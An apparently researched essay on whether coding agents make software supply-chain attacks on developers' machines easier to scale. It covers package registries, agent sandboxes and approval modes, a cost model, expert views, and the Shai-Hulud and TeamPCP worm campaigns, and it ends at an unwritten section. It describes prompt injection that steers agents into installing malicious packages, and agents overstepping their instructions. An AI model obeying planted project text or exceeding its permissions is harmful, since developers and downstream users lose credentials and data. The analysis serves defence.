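# Whether autonomous coding agents make supply-chain and developer-machine attacks easier to scale

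## Supply-chain attacks, developers' machines and coding agents

A software supply-chain attack reaches many victims by tampering with software they install or build on. The attacker alters one component, and the victims' own machines download it through ordinary distribution channels and run it. Software developers face this risk more than most computer users because a large part of their work is downloading other people's code. Since late 2025, many of them have handed some of that work to coding agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out software work by reading files, running commands and installing packages.

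Coding agents could affect these attacks in two ways. Attackers can use their own agents to save labour, and they can misuse or mislead agents that developers have installed. Either could make it easier to compromise thousands of developers' machines. Neither may change much, though, since attackers had been poisoning packages for years before coding agents existed. Judging this requires some knowledge of how the technology works and a quantitative definition of "easier".

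### How packages reach a machine

Most developers assemble much of a program from packages, which are bundles of reusable code published by other people. They download these from a package registry, a public store such as npm (for JavaScript and TypeScript) or PyPI (for Python). npm's registry held more than 1.7 million packages in September 2021, according to *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022). Packages depend on other packages, so when a developer asks for one, the installing program first fetches its dependencies, and their dependencies in turn, before unpacking the package the developer named. Much of the code that arrives is therefore code the developer didn't choose. Installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 others, according to earlier research cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026).

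Some packages also carry an install script, which is code that runs automatically when the package is installed. Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine. But the script runs before anyone has looked at the package, and it runs with the permissions of the user's account. GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* (2025) lists files, access keys and cloud credentials among the things the script can reach. (GitHub hosts a large share of the world's source code and also operates npm.) Only 2.2% of npm packages declare an install script, but a script in one widely used package runs for every project that depends on it.

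npm has since changed its default. Version 12, which became generally available in July 2026, does not run the install scripts of dependencies unless the developer has allowed them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. This closes the route that needed nothing from the victim beyond the installation itself. It does not close the others. Malicious code in a package can also run when the developer uses the package or tests it, a point that *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) made well before the change. And developers who have not upgraded keep the old behaviour.

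An attacker has two broad ways to get a malicious package onto a machine. One is to trick the victim into installing the wrong package, for example a typosquat, whose name resembles that of a genuine package. The other is to compromise a package the victim already trusts, usually by taking over the account of a maintainer (the person who publishes it). A typosquat reaches only people who install it by mistake, whereas a compromised package already has users, many of whom will receive the malicious version as a routine update.

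Most serious software projects have a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes the project's software. The pipeline also installs packages, often at every change to the code, and it may hold the credential that publishes the finished product. An attacker who compromises the pipeline can then use the project to distribute malware to its users. Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, describe attacks that use registries and build systems to reach hundreds of projects. The attackers use credentials stolen along the way both to spread the attack and to support later break-ins. Some attacks spread without a human operator. The Shai-Hulud worm, malicious software that copied itself from one npm maintainer's packages to the next, showed "how quickly a single foothold can ripple across dependencies", in the words of GitHub's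 *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025).

### Why attackers want developers' machines

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a user or a program. A developer's laptop may hold credentials for a company's private source code, for its cloud accounts (with any customer data and computing power there), and for publishing new versions of a package. A thief who steals a publishing token can reach beyond the developer's own files to the machines of people who install the package.

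Registries have started to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token. npm has long let developers create tokens that skip two-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code or fingerprint, in addition to a password) so that automated systems can publish without a person present. GitHub expects to stop these tokens from publishing directly around January 2027. They would still be able to prepare a release, but a person would have to approve it before the public could download it. As of December 2026, the tokens can still publish directly.

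Some developers' machines are worth far more to an attacker than others, because most developers maintain nothing that strangers install, while a few maintain packages that thousands of other projects depend on. An attacker who compromises a thousand machines at random may therefore get most of the value from a handful of them, but only if the attacker can identify that handful, which used to take a person's time.

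### What a coding agent does, and what it inherits

A chatbot asked for code returns it and leaves the rest to the programmer, while a coding agent can also run commands. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes a loop in which the model chooses a command, the command runs in the user's environment, and the output goes back to the model, which picks the next step. If the code fails to compile, the agent reads the error, changes the code and tries again, and it can install a library that is missing. The model usually runs in a data centre. The harness, which is the program that gives the model tools and decides which actions need approval, runs on the developer's side.

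By default, a coding agent's commands run as the user. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, writes of OpenAI's coding agent that "it can do everything the user can do". Vyskočil and colleagues say the same of any agent on a personal laptop, including access to the secrets and login credentials stored there. An agent therefore leaves the developer's access to the machine unchanged but adds a second way to use it, through text the agent responds to.

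Vendors limit the permissions an agent inherits by using a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system restricts what commands can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex can write only inside the project it is working on, has no network access, and asks before going beyond either limit. According to Wiesen, however, the default mode lets Codex read files almost anywhere on the machine. As recently as September 2025, when Wiesen joined the team, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users there had to choose between approving nearly every command and allowing everything.

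### Approval and auto-approval

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI coding into six levels by how much the user still decides. At level 0, the model suggests the next few words of code and the programmer accepts or ignores them. At level 3, the agent runs commands and installs packages while a person supervises and approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the person sees only the finished outcome, for instance a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project). At level 5, the agent starts tasks on its own and people only set the policy. The two changes that matter most for security come at level 3, where a flaw can first affect the developer's machine, and at level 4, where it can reach shared systems before anyone has checked. A level describes a way of using an agent, so the same product can work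 at level 2 for one developer and at level 4 for another.

Auto-approval, a mode in which the agent acts without asking the user before each command, moves an agent from level 3 towards level 4. In some versions nothing checks the agent's commands, while in others a second AI model reviews them in the user's place and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers both kinds. In August 2026, Anthropic made the reviewed kind, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. Codex has a similar optional reviewer.

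Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that relying on users to approve commands protected them less than it appeared to. Users approve 97% of the prompts they see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. In a more informative experiment, a research vendor working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

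The testers were working in an artificial environment, with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The company was more cautious in its earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The reviewer it used then missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. But Vyskočil and colleagues, who have no product of this kind to defend, expect that most developers asked to confirm every step will eventually "allow all". Manual approval is therefore a weak standard of comparison, and an attack that succeeds against an agent on auto-approval might well have succeeded if the same developer had been approving each command.

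### Three threat models

A threat model describes who attacks, from what position and by what means. Three threat models recur in discussions of coding agents, and they are easy to confuse because each involves an agent and a compromised developer.

**Attackers can run agents themselves.** The victim need not use AI at all. The attacker's agent might write malicious code, study possible targets or sort through stolen data. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because tailoring an attack to each victim cost too much, and that agents lower that cost and increase what the attacker can extract from each system. Approval prompts and sandboxes on the victim's side don't affect how well the agent does this work.

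**Malware already on the machine misuses the victim's agent.** The malware arrives by some other route, perhaps a poisoned package, and then uses a coding agent that is already installed, logged in and paid for. The agent doesn't obviously give it more access, because malware running under the developer's account already has that account's permissions. But the agent might help the attacker judge which of ten thousand files are worth taking. Whether it does this better than an ordinary search program is an empirical question.

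**The attacker misleads the victim's agent into installing something harmful.** The machine contains nothing hostile until the agent fetches it. The attacker may use prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads and then follows as an instruction. The attacker may also offer a harmful package with a plausible name, or a harmful skill, which is a downloadable bundle of instructions and code that extends what an agent can do. Jha and colleagues point out that agents often install dependencies automatically while solving a task, so one compromised dependency can reach many projects with no further effort by the attacker. But a developer who installs a trusted package just after it is compromised is harmed with or without an agent. The agent makes a difference only if it installs something the developer would have refused, or installs packages more often, and researchers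 have begun to test for this directly.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, or a goal of the model's own. Only prompt injection requires an attacker to influence the agent. An honest mistake can still help an attacker, though, because typosquatting relies on mistaking a malicious package's name for a legitimate one.

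A single campaign could combine all three models, but they need separate treatment because evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a criminal's use of an agent to write malware is evidence about the work that crime requires, but not about how easily other people's agents can be misled.

### What "easier to scale" means

Attackers who want money have to cover their costs. The economic model in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) starts from this point: they go ahead only if the expected payoff is positive. For an attack on many developers' machines the cost side fits on one line:

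cost per compromised machine = (F + n·v) / (n·p)

F is the fixed cost of the campaign, which the attacker pays once regardless of how many machines are targeted. The number of machines targeted is n, the cost of each additional target is v, and the chance that an attempt on a given machine succeeds is p. The numerator is the total cost, and the denominator is the expected number of compromised machines. By this measure, an attack becomes easier to scale when the cost per compromised machine falls. The fraction does not include the value taken from each machine, which is compared with the cost separately.

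The same expression can be written as F/(n·p) + v/p, which shows more clearly how size helps an attacker. The first term shrinks as the campaign grows, but the second does not, because each success still takes an average of 1/p attempts, including the failed ones.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker approaches 1,000 developers one at a time, each with a tailored message. Preparation costs $10,000, each approach takes $50 of labor, and 2% succeed. The attacker spends $60,000 and gets 20 machines at $3,000 each, of which $2,500 pays for the individual approaches. If an agent writes the messages and cuts the cost of each approach to $5, the cost per machine falls by three quarters, to $750. Even if the approaches cost nothing, preparation would still cost $500 per machine.

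Now suppose the attacker poisons a package instead. Preparation again costs $10,000 and p is again 2%, but the attacker can reach 100,000 machines, and each additional download costs practically nothing. The attacker gets 2,000 machines at $5 each. Because v is already close to zero, agents can help only by lowering F or by raising p, n or the value taken. Halving F would lower the cost to $2.50 per machine, but that is very unlikely to sway an attacker who already found $5 acceptable.

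*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, which Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research presented in 2010, calls an attack scalable when its cost is almost independent of the number of users attacked, and contrasts this with targeted attacks, which require effort for each user. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports Herley's conclusion that when rewards grow in proportion to the number of victims and costs grow more slowly, "you attack everyone as often as possible". Package attacks were scalable by this definition before coding agents arrived. The most obvious change agents could make is to lower the per-user cost of targeted attacks until it is little more than that of indiscriminate ones.

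The fixed cost matters more when a package has fewer potential victims. With 1,000 potential victims, the same poisoned package costs the attacker $500 per compromised machine. If an agent did most of the preparation and F fell to $500, the cost per machine would be $25. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) makes this argument about software in general. It models an attack's value as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of developing the attack. The paper notes that a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have mostly left unpopular software alone. Cheaper preparation would remove that protection, and thousands of obscure packages might become worth attacking even if the cost per machine hardly changed for the most popular ones.

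Attackers can also take more from each machine without paying more to get in. If each of the 2,000 machines yields $20 from a generic theft of passwords, the campaign brings in $40,000. If a language model searches each machine for the credential that matters and raises the average to $60, the campaign brings in $120,000, and access still costs $5 per machine. The search adds its own cost. Carlini and colleagues ran language models over half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. The models found about twice as many passwords as a conventional scanning tool, but cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, against $1.50 for the tool. That is 40 to 67 cents per employee at 2025 prices, which is trivial compared with the value of a stolen cloud account but a serious expense if nearly every machine holds nothing worth stealing.

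The formula is crude, and it is most likely to mislead because it treats p as a fixed number. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, the chance of success depends on what the attacker and the defender each spend. A cheaper attempt may therefore be less likely to succeed. In the tailored campaign above, if using an agent cuts v from $50 to $5 but its clumsy messages lower p from 2% to 0.5%, each machine still costs the attacker $3,000.

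Attempts are not independent either. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that worms and shared malware scale extremely well, but that a defence that stops one copy will typically stop them all. A price of $5 is therefore an average over campaigns with very different results. In some, the package stays up for days. In others, the registry removes it within the hour and the attacker gets almost nothing for $10,000. Agents might make attempts more varied and so less likely to fail together. Lohn's mathematics suggests that this would help attackers less than one might fear, provided the defences are also independent. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of any breach to about one in a thousand against five independent attempts. An eleventh such layer would multiply p by 0.43 and more than double the attacker's cost per machine.

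Finally, F is the sum of many costs. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking how AI changes the cost of each stage of an attack. An agent that eliminates the cost of a cheap stage lowers F only slightly. The expensive stage may be one the agent cannot do, or one that someone else has already completed and published.

Each disputed question about coding agents bears on some of these terms and leaves the others alone.

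| Term | How agents might change it | Questions that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| F, fixed cost | Less human labour in preparing a campaign | Do agents save attackers labour? Can an agent repeat a known attack on its own? |
| v, cost per target | Cheaper research and tailoring for each victim | Do agents save attackers labour? |
| n, machines targeted | More installations, with less human choice in each | How far do package attacks spread without AI? Do agents install packages a person would refuse? |
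| p, chance of success | Agents that are easier, or harder, to mislead than people | Do agents install packages a person would refuse? Do defences cancel the advantage? |
| Value taken per machine | Better selection of what to steal | Do agents on a victim's machine help the intruder? Do defences cancel the advantage? |

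## Three views on whether agents make these attacks easier to scale

Published opinion on coding agents and supply-chain attacks falls roughly into three positions. Some researchers think agents make attacks easier to carry out. Others think agents change little, because attackers already had enough of what agents provide. A third group expects defenders to gain at least as much as attackers. A person can hold more than one of these views. Google's threat analysts, for example, argue that agents are helping attackers and are also the best defence. Many of those giving opinions work for security vendors, which have a reason to describe the threat as large, or for AI companies, which have a reason to describe their models as the remedy, though that doesn't make them wrong.

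### Agents lower the cost of an attack

John Hultquist is chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. He thinks we can now assume that all attackers use AI in some capacity, and that the hardest problem will come when they use AI agents, "creating a scaled, faster adversary" (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). Hultquist was talking about hacking in general, but his reasoning also applies to attacks on developers.

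In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, the same group expects agents to take over from human operators. Spies linked to China had turned to Google's Gemini model in the middle of break-ins, apparently for technical advice on the next step. An agent could find the same advice and act on it without waiting for the operator, so one person could supervise several break-ins at once. The group also expects agents to react sooner when a new weakness appears.

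The piece concedes that attackers could already do most of what they had used AI for, given enough resources. This is consistent with the first view, which is about how much money and time attacks take. If a task used to require a translator or a year of study and now requires a subscription, attackers need less of both, even though nothing new has become possible. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards the "industrial-scale application of generative models".

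Speed itself helps attackers, because a stolen credential works only until its owner replaces it and a poisoned package infects new machines only until the registry removes it. An attacker who can use what they steal within minutes therefore gets more from the same theft. Hultquist expects criminals to favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to", and cites a group that used AI to run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

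*Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a statement by Amazon, which sells cloud computing and AI models, that generative AI is "already changing what malicious software packages look like". If AI helps attackers disguise malware as ordinary software, each package should be more likely to pass a quick inspection.

The arguments so far concern the attacker's agent. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) give the clearest statement of a quite different argument, about the victim's agent, in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. (Bagmar gives a Microsoft address, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub sells one of the coding agents they tested.) They start from a weakness that long predates agents, which they call the "install gap". When a developer installs a package, the installer does not check that it is the package the developer meant, that it comes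 from a source the developer trusts, or that the version is free of known flaws.

They argue that the gap was survivable because developers pause briefly before installing something, and in that pause they may notice an odd spelling or an unfamiliar source. Nobody designed this pause as a safeguard. Agents, in their words, "remove that human from the loop". An agent asked to set up a project reads the project's instructions and installs what they list, faster than a person would and often on auto-approval.

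If they are right, the attacker's preparation takes less work too. Someone who can influence a project's written instructions would not need to break into the registry or the developer's machine, find a flaw in any software, or put malicious code in the project. The model's safety training might not help either. Bagmar and Saraf argue that models refuse openly malicious requests but comply when the same intent reaches them through ordinary project documents. The user has, after all, asked the model to follow such documents.

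It is unclear how much protection the human pause provided. Bagmar and Saraf cite research showing that developers judge packages by reputation and do not review the code. They also note that an obsolete PyPI package called sklearn still gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who mean a different package, scikit-learn. Many of those downloads presumably come from automated systems, but a person originally entered the wrong name without noticing. Bagmar and Saraf accept that the gap existed before agents and say only that agents widen it. Whether agents do so depends on what people would have done with the same instructions.

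Google's analysts also think developers have probably become less careful about other people's packages because AI assistants have sped up software development. This effect is less direct, since it doesn't depend on an agent installing anything by itself. According to Coker, the AI boom has also multiplied the open-source components available to poison. In the cost formula, n rises because developers install more packages, and p rises because they check them less carefully.

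Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the package-security company Socket, makes a broader version of the point. According to Gooding's summary of his 2026 talk in *How AI Agents Expand the Software Supply Chain Attack Surface*, existing security infrastructure is built on the assumption that a person decides which code to trust, but agents increasingly make that decision themselves.

### Agents change little

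Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, finds most discussion of AI malware "annoying". He objects that "volume has never been the issue". *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) reports his view from an interview for Expel, the security company where he works. Criminals had built botnets (networks of hijacked computers) of hundreds of thousands and even millions of machines before they had any AI. If the number of machines was never what limited an attack, a tool that reaches more machines does not remove the limit.

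Hutchins also tried using AI to write malware, both as an expert and playing a novice. The novice mostly got programs that didn't work. Hutchins found that moderately skilled attackers would get working programs built from very common techniques, because language models tend towards the most common answer. Security software detects those techniques best. The expert worked a little faster but learned no new technique. Hutchins and a colleague at Expel, Aaron Walton, accept that AI lets more people attempt more attacks at lower cost, but deny that the best attacks have improved. On this account, AI lowers the cost of an attempt mainly for people whose attempts rarely succeed, so the cost per compromised machine may hardly change.

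Hutchins also argued in the April 2026 interview that language models cannot truly reason, and that an attack running from start to finish without human direction would need systems that didn't yet exist. That part of the interview is now less convincing. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can carry out multi-stage network attacks autonomously. A sceptic can still make the argument about volume, which doesn't depend on the one about reasoning.

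University researchers with no security product to sell make the most developed case for this view. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) treat cybercrime as an economy of small start-ups, most of which already run on scripts and services that other people made. They argue that writing code "was not a rate limiting step for scale and success". In their account, dull work holds these businesses back, such as administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into spendable money, and police and technology companies try to make it harder.

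The paper uses an existing model in which a criminal technique has to pass several hurdles before it becomes a large business. Its users have to acquire the skills and resources to begin, find a way to grow, get through bottlenecks and avoid determined defenders. Even then, growth stops when too many competitors chase the same victims. Easier programming lowers only one of these hurdles. It may also increase competition, because if attacks become easier for everyone, more people will be trying to sell the same sort of stolen goods. The paper reports that since January 2026, forum members have often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

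Suppose a poisoned package collects credentials from 2,000 machines, but the thief can use the credentials from only 50 before the owners notice and replace the rest. An agent that halves the cost of preparing the package saves the thief some money but doesn't change the income. To increase it, an agent would have to help choose the most profitable 50 or exploit more than 50 in time. Supporters of the first view think agents can do this, so the example doesn't refute them, but it shows that writing the malware may be the least important thing an agent could help with.

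Hughes and colleagues also object to the evidence usually offered for the first view. They argue that what well-funded researchers can do in a laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals do, because an old script that works may take less work than a new tool that has to be configured and checked. They add that security companies have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend. Both objections seem fair to me as general cautions, but they do not settle what the experiments show.

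Their own evidence comes from forums that anyone can join, so it cannot show what closed groups or state-backed hackers are doing. This gap matters because Amazon attributes the recent surge in open-source supply-chain attacks to a North Korean group.

For package attacks, the hardest thing for an attacker to get may be the right to publish. In July 2025 Aboukhadijeh described an npm attack that began with emails pretending to come from npm. Maintainers typed in their passwords, and the attackers used them to publish malicious versions of trusted packages. On whether agents had played a part, Aboukhadijeh said "Not really", beyond making certain tokens a little easier to steal (transcript in Gooding, 2025, *AI + a16z Podcast*). A stolen publishing account can be more useful to an attacker than any amount of extra code, and having a coding agent does not give the attacker that access.

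The sceptics' last argument is that AI can make malware less effective. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, by the cloud security company Wiz, examines four cases from July and August 2025 in which malware sent requests to a language model and relied on the answers. One involved poisoned packages of the build tool Nx. Wiz found nothing the attackers did with AI that they could not have done with code written beforehand. Such code can be tested, whereas the model's code differed each time it ran and failed in a number of cases, sometimes because the model refused. Calls to a commercial AI service also probably leave a record that investigators can read, and the service can cut the attacker off. Wiz considers whether the attackers hoped to evade detection, but concludes that they probably used AI "just for the novelty of it".

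The complaint about reliability is the most likely to weaken as models improve, and they have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Wiz itself calls these cases a first step towards malware that uses AI to spread or adapt to its surroundings.

Other analysts reach similar conclusions about AI-enabled attacks in general. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes state hackers' use of AI as "refinements to capabilities that the actors already possessed". Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, warns against counting ordinary malware as AI malware just because it carries the name of an AI product. Attackers use the name to persuade people to download the malware.

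### Agents help defenders as much or more

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers the most optimistic argument. Its engineers used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws and fixed 271 of them in a single release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. When finding a flaw takes months of expert work, an attacker can spend those months on one target, but a defender can't spend them on every line of code. If a model makes every flaw easy to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," because a program has a finite number of flaws and defenders can in principle find and fix them all.

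The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). Mozilla can do both because it controls Firefox and its updates, but a volunteer who maintains a small package may not be able to do either.

Anthropic, which sells the model Mozilla used, supports the same conclusion with the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to make it fail. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but they are now also a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves. Anthropic expects language models to follow the same course and favour defenders in the long run, though it says attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. It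 says its Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work before similar capabilities spread to people who would misuse them.

Mozilla's argument is hard to apply to package attacks because the supply of malicious packages isn't finite. Attackers make them deliberately and can make another after the registry removes one, whereas a flaw is a mistake already in the program, and fixing it removes it for good.

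Malicious packages might follow only a few patterns, even if agents can produce many more of them. *autoextdetector*, an account of an open-source detection agent, reports that about 230,000 records of malicious npm and PyPI packages cluster into five recurring kinds of behaviour, which explain most of the collection. It argues that defenders who cover these behaviours don't have to chase each package. Similarly, Hutchins says that malware gains little by rewriting its own code, because modern security software watches what a program does. If this also holds for packages, an agent that produces a thousand variants of one attack gives the attacker far fewer than a thousand separate chances to succeed.

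The other half of the defenders' case is that AI lets them work at scale too. An attacker has to publish a package before strangers can install it, and once it is public, defenders can use a model to examine it. Aboukhadijeh says Socket began using language models to examine every open-source package because the task involved "too much scale for a human to handle". So Aboukhadijeh, who warns that agents install code nobody has checked, is still "more optimistic", in Gooding's words, about what AI does for defenders. Both views suit Socket, which sells automated package scanning, but they are consistent with each other.

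Google's threat group holds a similar view. Its example is malware from one of the npm attacks, which no security vendor's scanner flagged on VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. A language-model feature on the same service flagged it as a "severe security threat", according to The Cipher Brief. This is a single case that Google chose. Joyce, writing as head of Google's threat intelligence business in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, says that defenders made significant advances with AI while attackers were "trying to do the same". Google has a commercial interest in both claims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes both attackers' shift to autonomous attacks and the Google product that defends against them.

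On this view, speed is a reason to automate the defence as well. In *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, Nichols (2026) argues that defenders cannot respond effectively if they still depend entirely on "human-scale review cycles". Nichols manages the security business at Elastic, which sells automated defence tools.

Defenders can also restore the check that disappeared when agents took over installation. Bagmar and Saraf propose a program that verifies each package's name, source and version before any of its code runs. It applies the same rules to every package, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment grew less careful as the prompts went on. The program would be fairly ordinary software and need not use AI. Bagmar and Saraf make one of the best arguments that agents increase the danger, but they think this program would remove most of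 that danger if people install it.

It is less clear whether the agent itself could do the checking. In the 2025 podcast, Aboukhadijeh said that agents were taking over judgement calls from humans and were fallible in some of the same ways. The investor Joel de la Garza was more hopeful. He had pasted sophisticated phishing messages into ChatGPT, which identified them, and he expected such systems to become "little guardian angels". Aboukhadijeh thought that was probably right, but still worried about people taking themselves out of the loop.

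### Where the views part

These positions are partly compatible. Someone could agree with Hutchins that attackers never lacked volume, agree with Bagmar and Saraf that agents will install things a careful person would not, and still expect defenders to end up with the advantage. The positions differ on five points, and the evidence on one does not settle the others.

1. Whether labour was the limit. Google's analysts expect attacks to grow as agents replace people. Hutchins replies that criminals could hijack machines by the million before they had AI. Hughes and colleagues reply that criminals already had ready-made scripts, and that administration and turning the proceeds into money held them back more than coding did. For package attacks, publishing rights may also have been scarcer than labour.
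2. Whether agents save labour. Even if skilled work was scarce, an agent helps only if its output needs less checking and repair than the work it replaces. Hutchins found a modest gain for an expert and almost none for a novice, while Google reports criminals doing in hours what used to need a team or more time.
3. Whether victims' agents add to the harm. Malware might use an installed agent to find better loot, though Wiz thinks ordinary code would have served the attackers better. An agent might also install a harmful package that its user would have refused, as Bagmar and Saraf argue.
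4. Whether agents can run a whole attack. If a person still has to step in at one stage, that person's time limits how many attacks can run at once. If not, the attacker can add attacks by paying for more computing.
5. Whether defence keeps up. Mozilla and Anthropic expect cheap inspection to favour defenders in the long run. Much depends on how long that takes, and on how many developers and maintainers adopt the protections in the meantime.

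## How far package attacks spread without AI

The best record of how package attacks spread comes from Shai-Hulud, a family of npm worms that struck in September and November 2025 and then repeatedly through 2026. The worms did not need an AI model to spread, so they give a baseline for measuring what coding agents add.

### The 2025 worms

Socket disclosed the first worm on 15 September 2025. Unit 42 (2025) suspects that the attackers began with phishing emails that appeared to come from npm and asked developers to update their login settings. On an infected machine, the malware collected credentials and posted them in a public GitHub repository under the victim's own account. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of the victim's other packages. When other maintainers installed those versions, the malware repeated the process on their machines.

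As in other package attacks, each additional victim took the attacker almost no extra effort, but the worm needed maintainers to spread. A developer who publishes no packages can lose credentials but can't pass the worm on through npm, and the outbreak keeps growing only if each infected maintainer infects more than one other maintainer on average.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that more than 500 npm packages had been compromised by 23 September. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) gave the same figure at the end of the month and said it was still rising.

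The November version ran earlier in the installation, which Unit 42 says greatly widened its reach on developers' machines and in build pipelines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog counted 796 infected packages, with more than 20 million weekly downloads between them. Expel's *Stories from the SOC* lists packages from Zapier, PostHog and Postman among them. If the malware could neither steal credentials nor send them out, it tried to destroy the files in the user's home folder, though Datadog's analysis doesn't show how often this happened.

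Unit 42 traced the more than 25,000 malicious GitHub repositories reported in November to about 350 users, or roughly 70 repositories each. The number of users better indicates how many people the worm had reached than the number of repositories does.

### The 2026 campaign

Neither CISA nor Unit 42 named a culprit for the 2025 worms. The suspect in the 2026 campaign is TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) dates the group's rise to late 2025 and says it hid malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools and extorted the victims.

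In late March 2026, TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular projects, including the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP got in through poisoned PyPI packages and malicious contributions to the projects' code, then stole cloud and GitHub credentials from build pipelines. TeamPCP worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to make money from the stolen credentials.

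The worm returned on 22 April, when attackers published an infected version of the command-line tool for the password manager Bitwarden. A week later, attackers infected four packages that developers use to build software for SAP's business systems. Together, the packages had about 570,000 weekly downloads. This second attack gave the campaign its name, Mini Shai-Hulud. Unit 42 found the same custom components in both attacks, which suggests one author or at least one shared set of tools.

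The attack on TanStack, a popular set of web-development packages, began on 11 May and was technically the most impressive. The attackers combined three weaknesses in the project's build pipeline, none of which would have been enough alone, to capture the temporary credential the pipeline uses to publish. They did this without phishing a maintainer or stealing a maintainer's password. According to *Postmortem*, TanStack's own account (Linsley, 2026), they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The releases carried valid certificates of origin because TanStack's pipeline had built them. An outside researcher noticed within 20 minutes, but by then the worm had credentials it could use to keep spreading.

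On 19 May, the attackers took over a single maintainer's account and used it to infect 323 packages, many of them from AntV, a family of charting tools. Unit 42 counted 639 malicious versions in about an hour. Flashpoint's *The Mini Shai-Hulud Worm and the New Era of CI/CD Exploitation* (2026) reports 637 in 22 minutes. The wave was this large almost entirely because the maintainer could publish so many packages. With the same script and an ordinary developer's account, an attacker would have infected a few packages or none.

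A few machines also accounted for some of the most serious thefts. OpenAI found two affected employee devices. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud Copycats and the TanStack Wave* (2026) reports that the code repositories those devices could access held the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps as genuine, which OpenAI had to replace. The AI company Mistral found one affected device. TeamPCP then offered what it said was 5 gigabytes of Mistral's source code for $25,000, though Mistral did not confirm the theft. According to Flashpoint, the group copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after poisoning one employee's development environment.

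Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP on 26 August (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*). The police estimate that the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and that the thieves took over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*).

### Reconciling the counts for May

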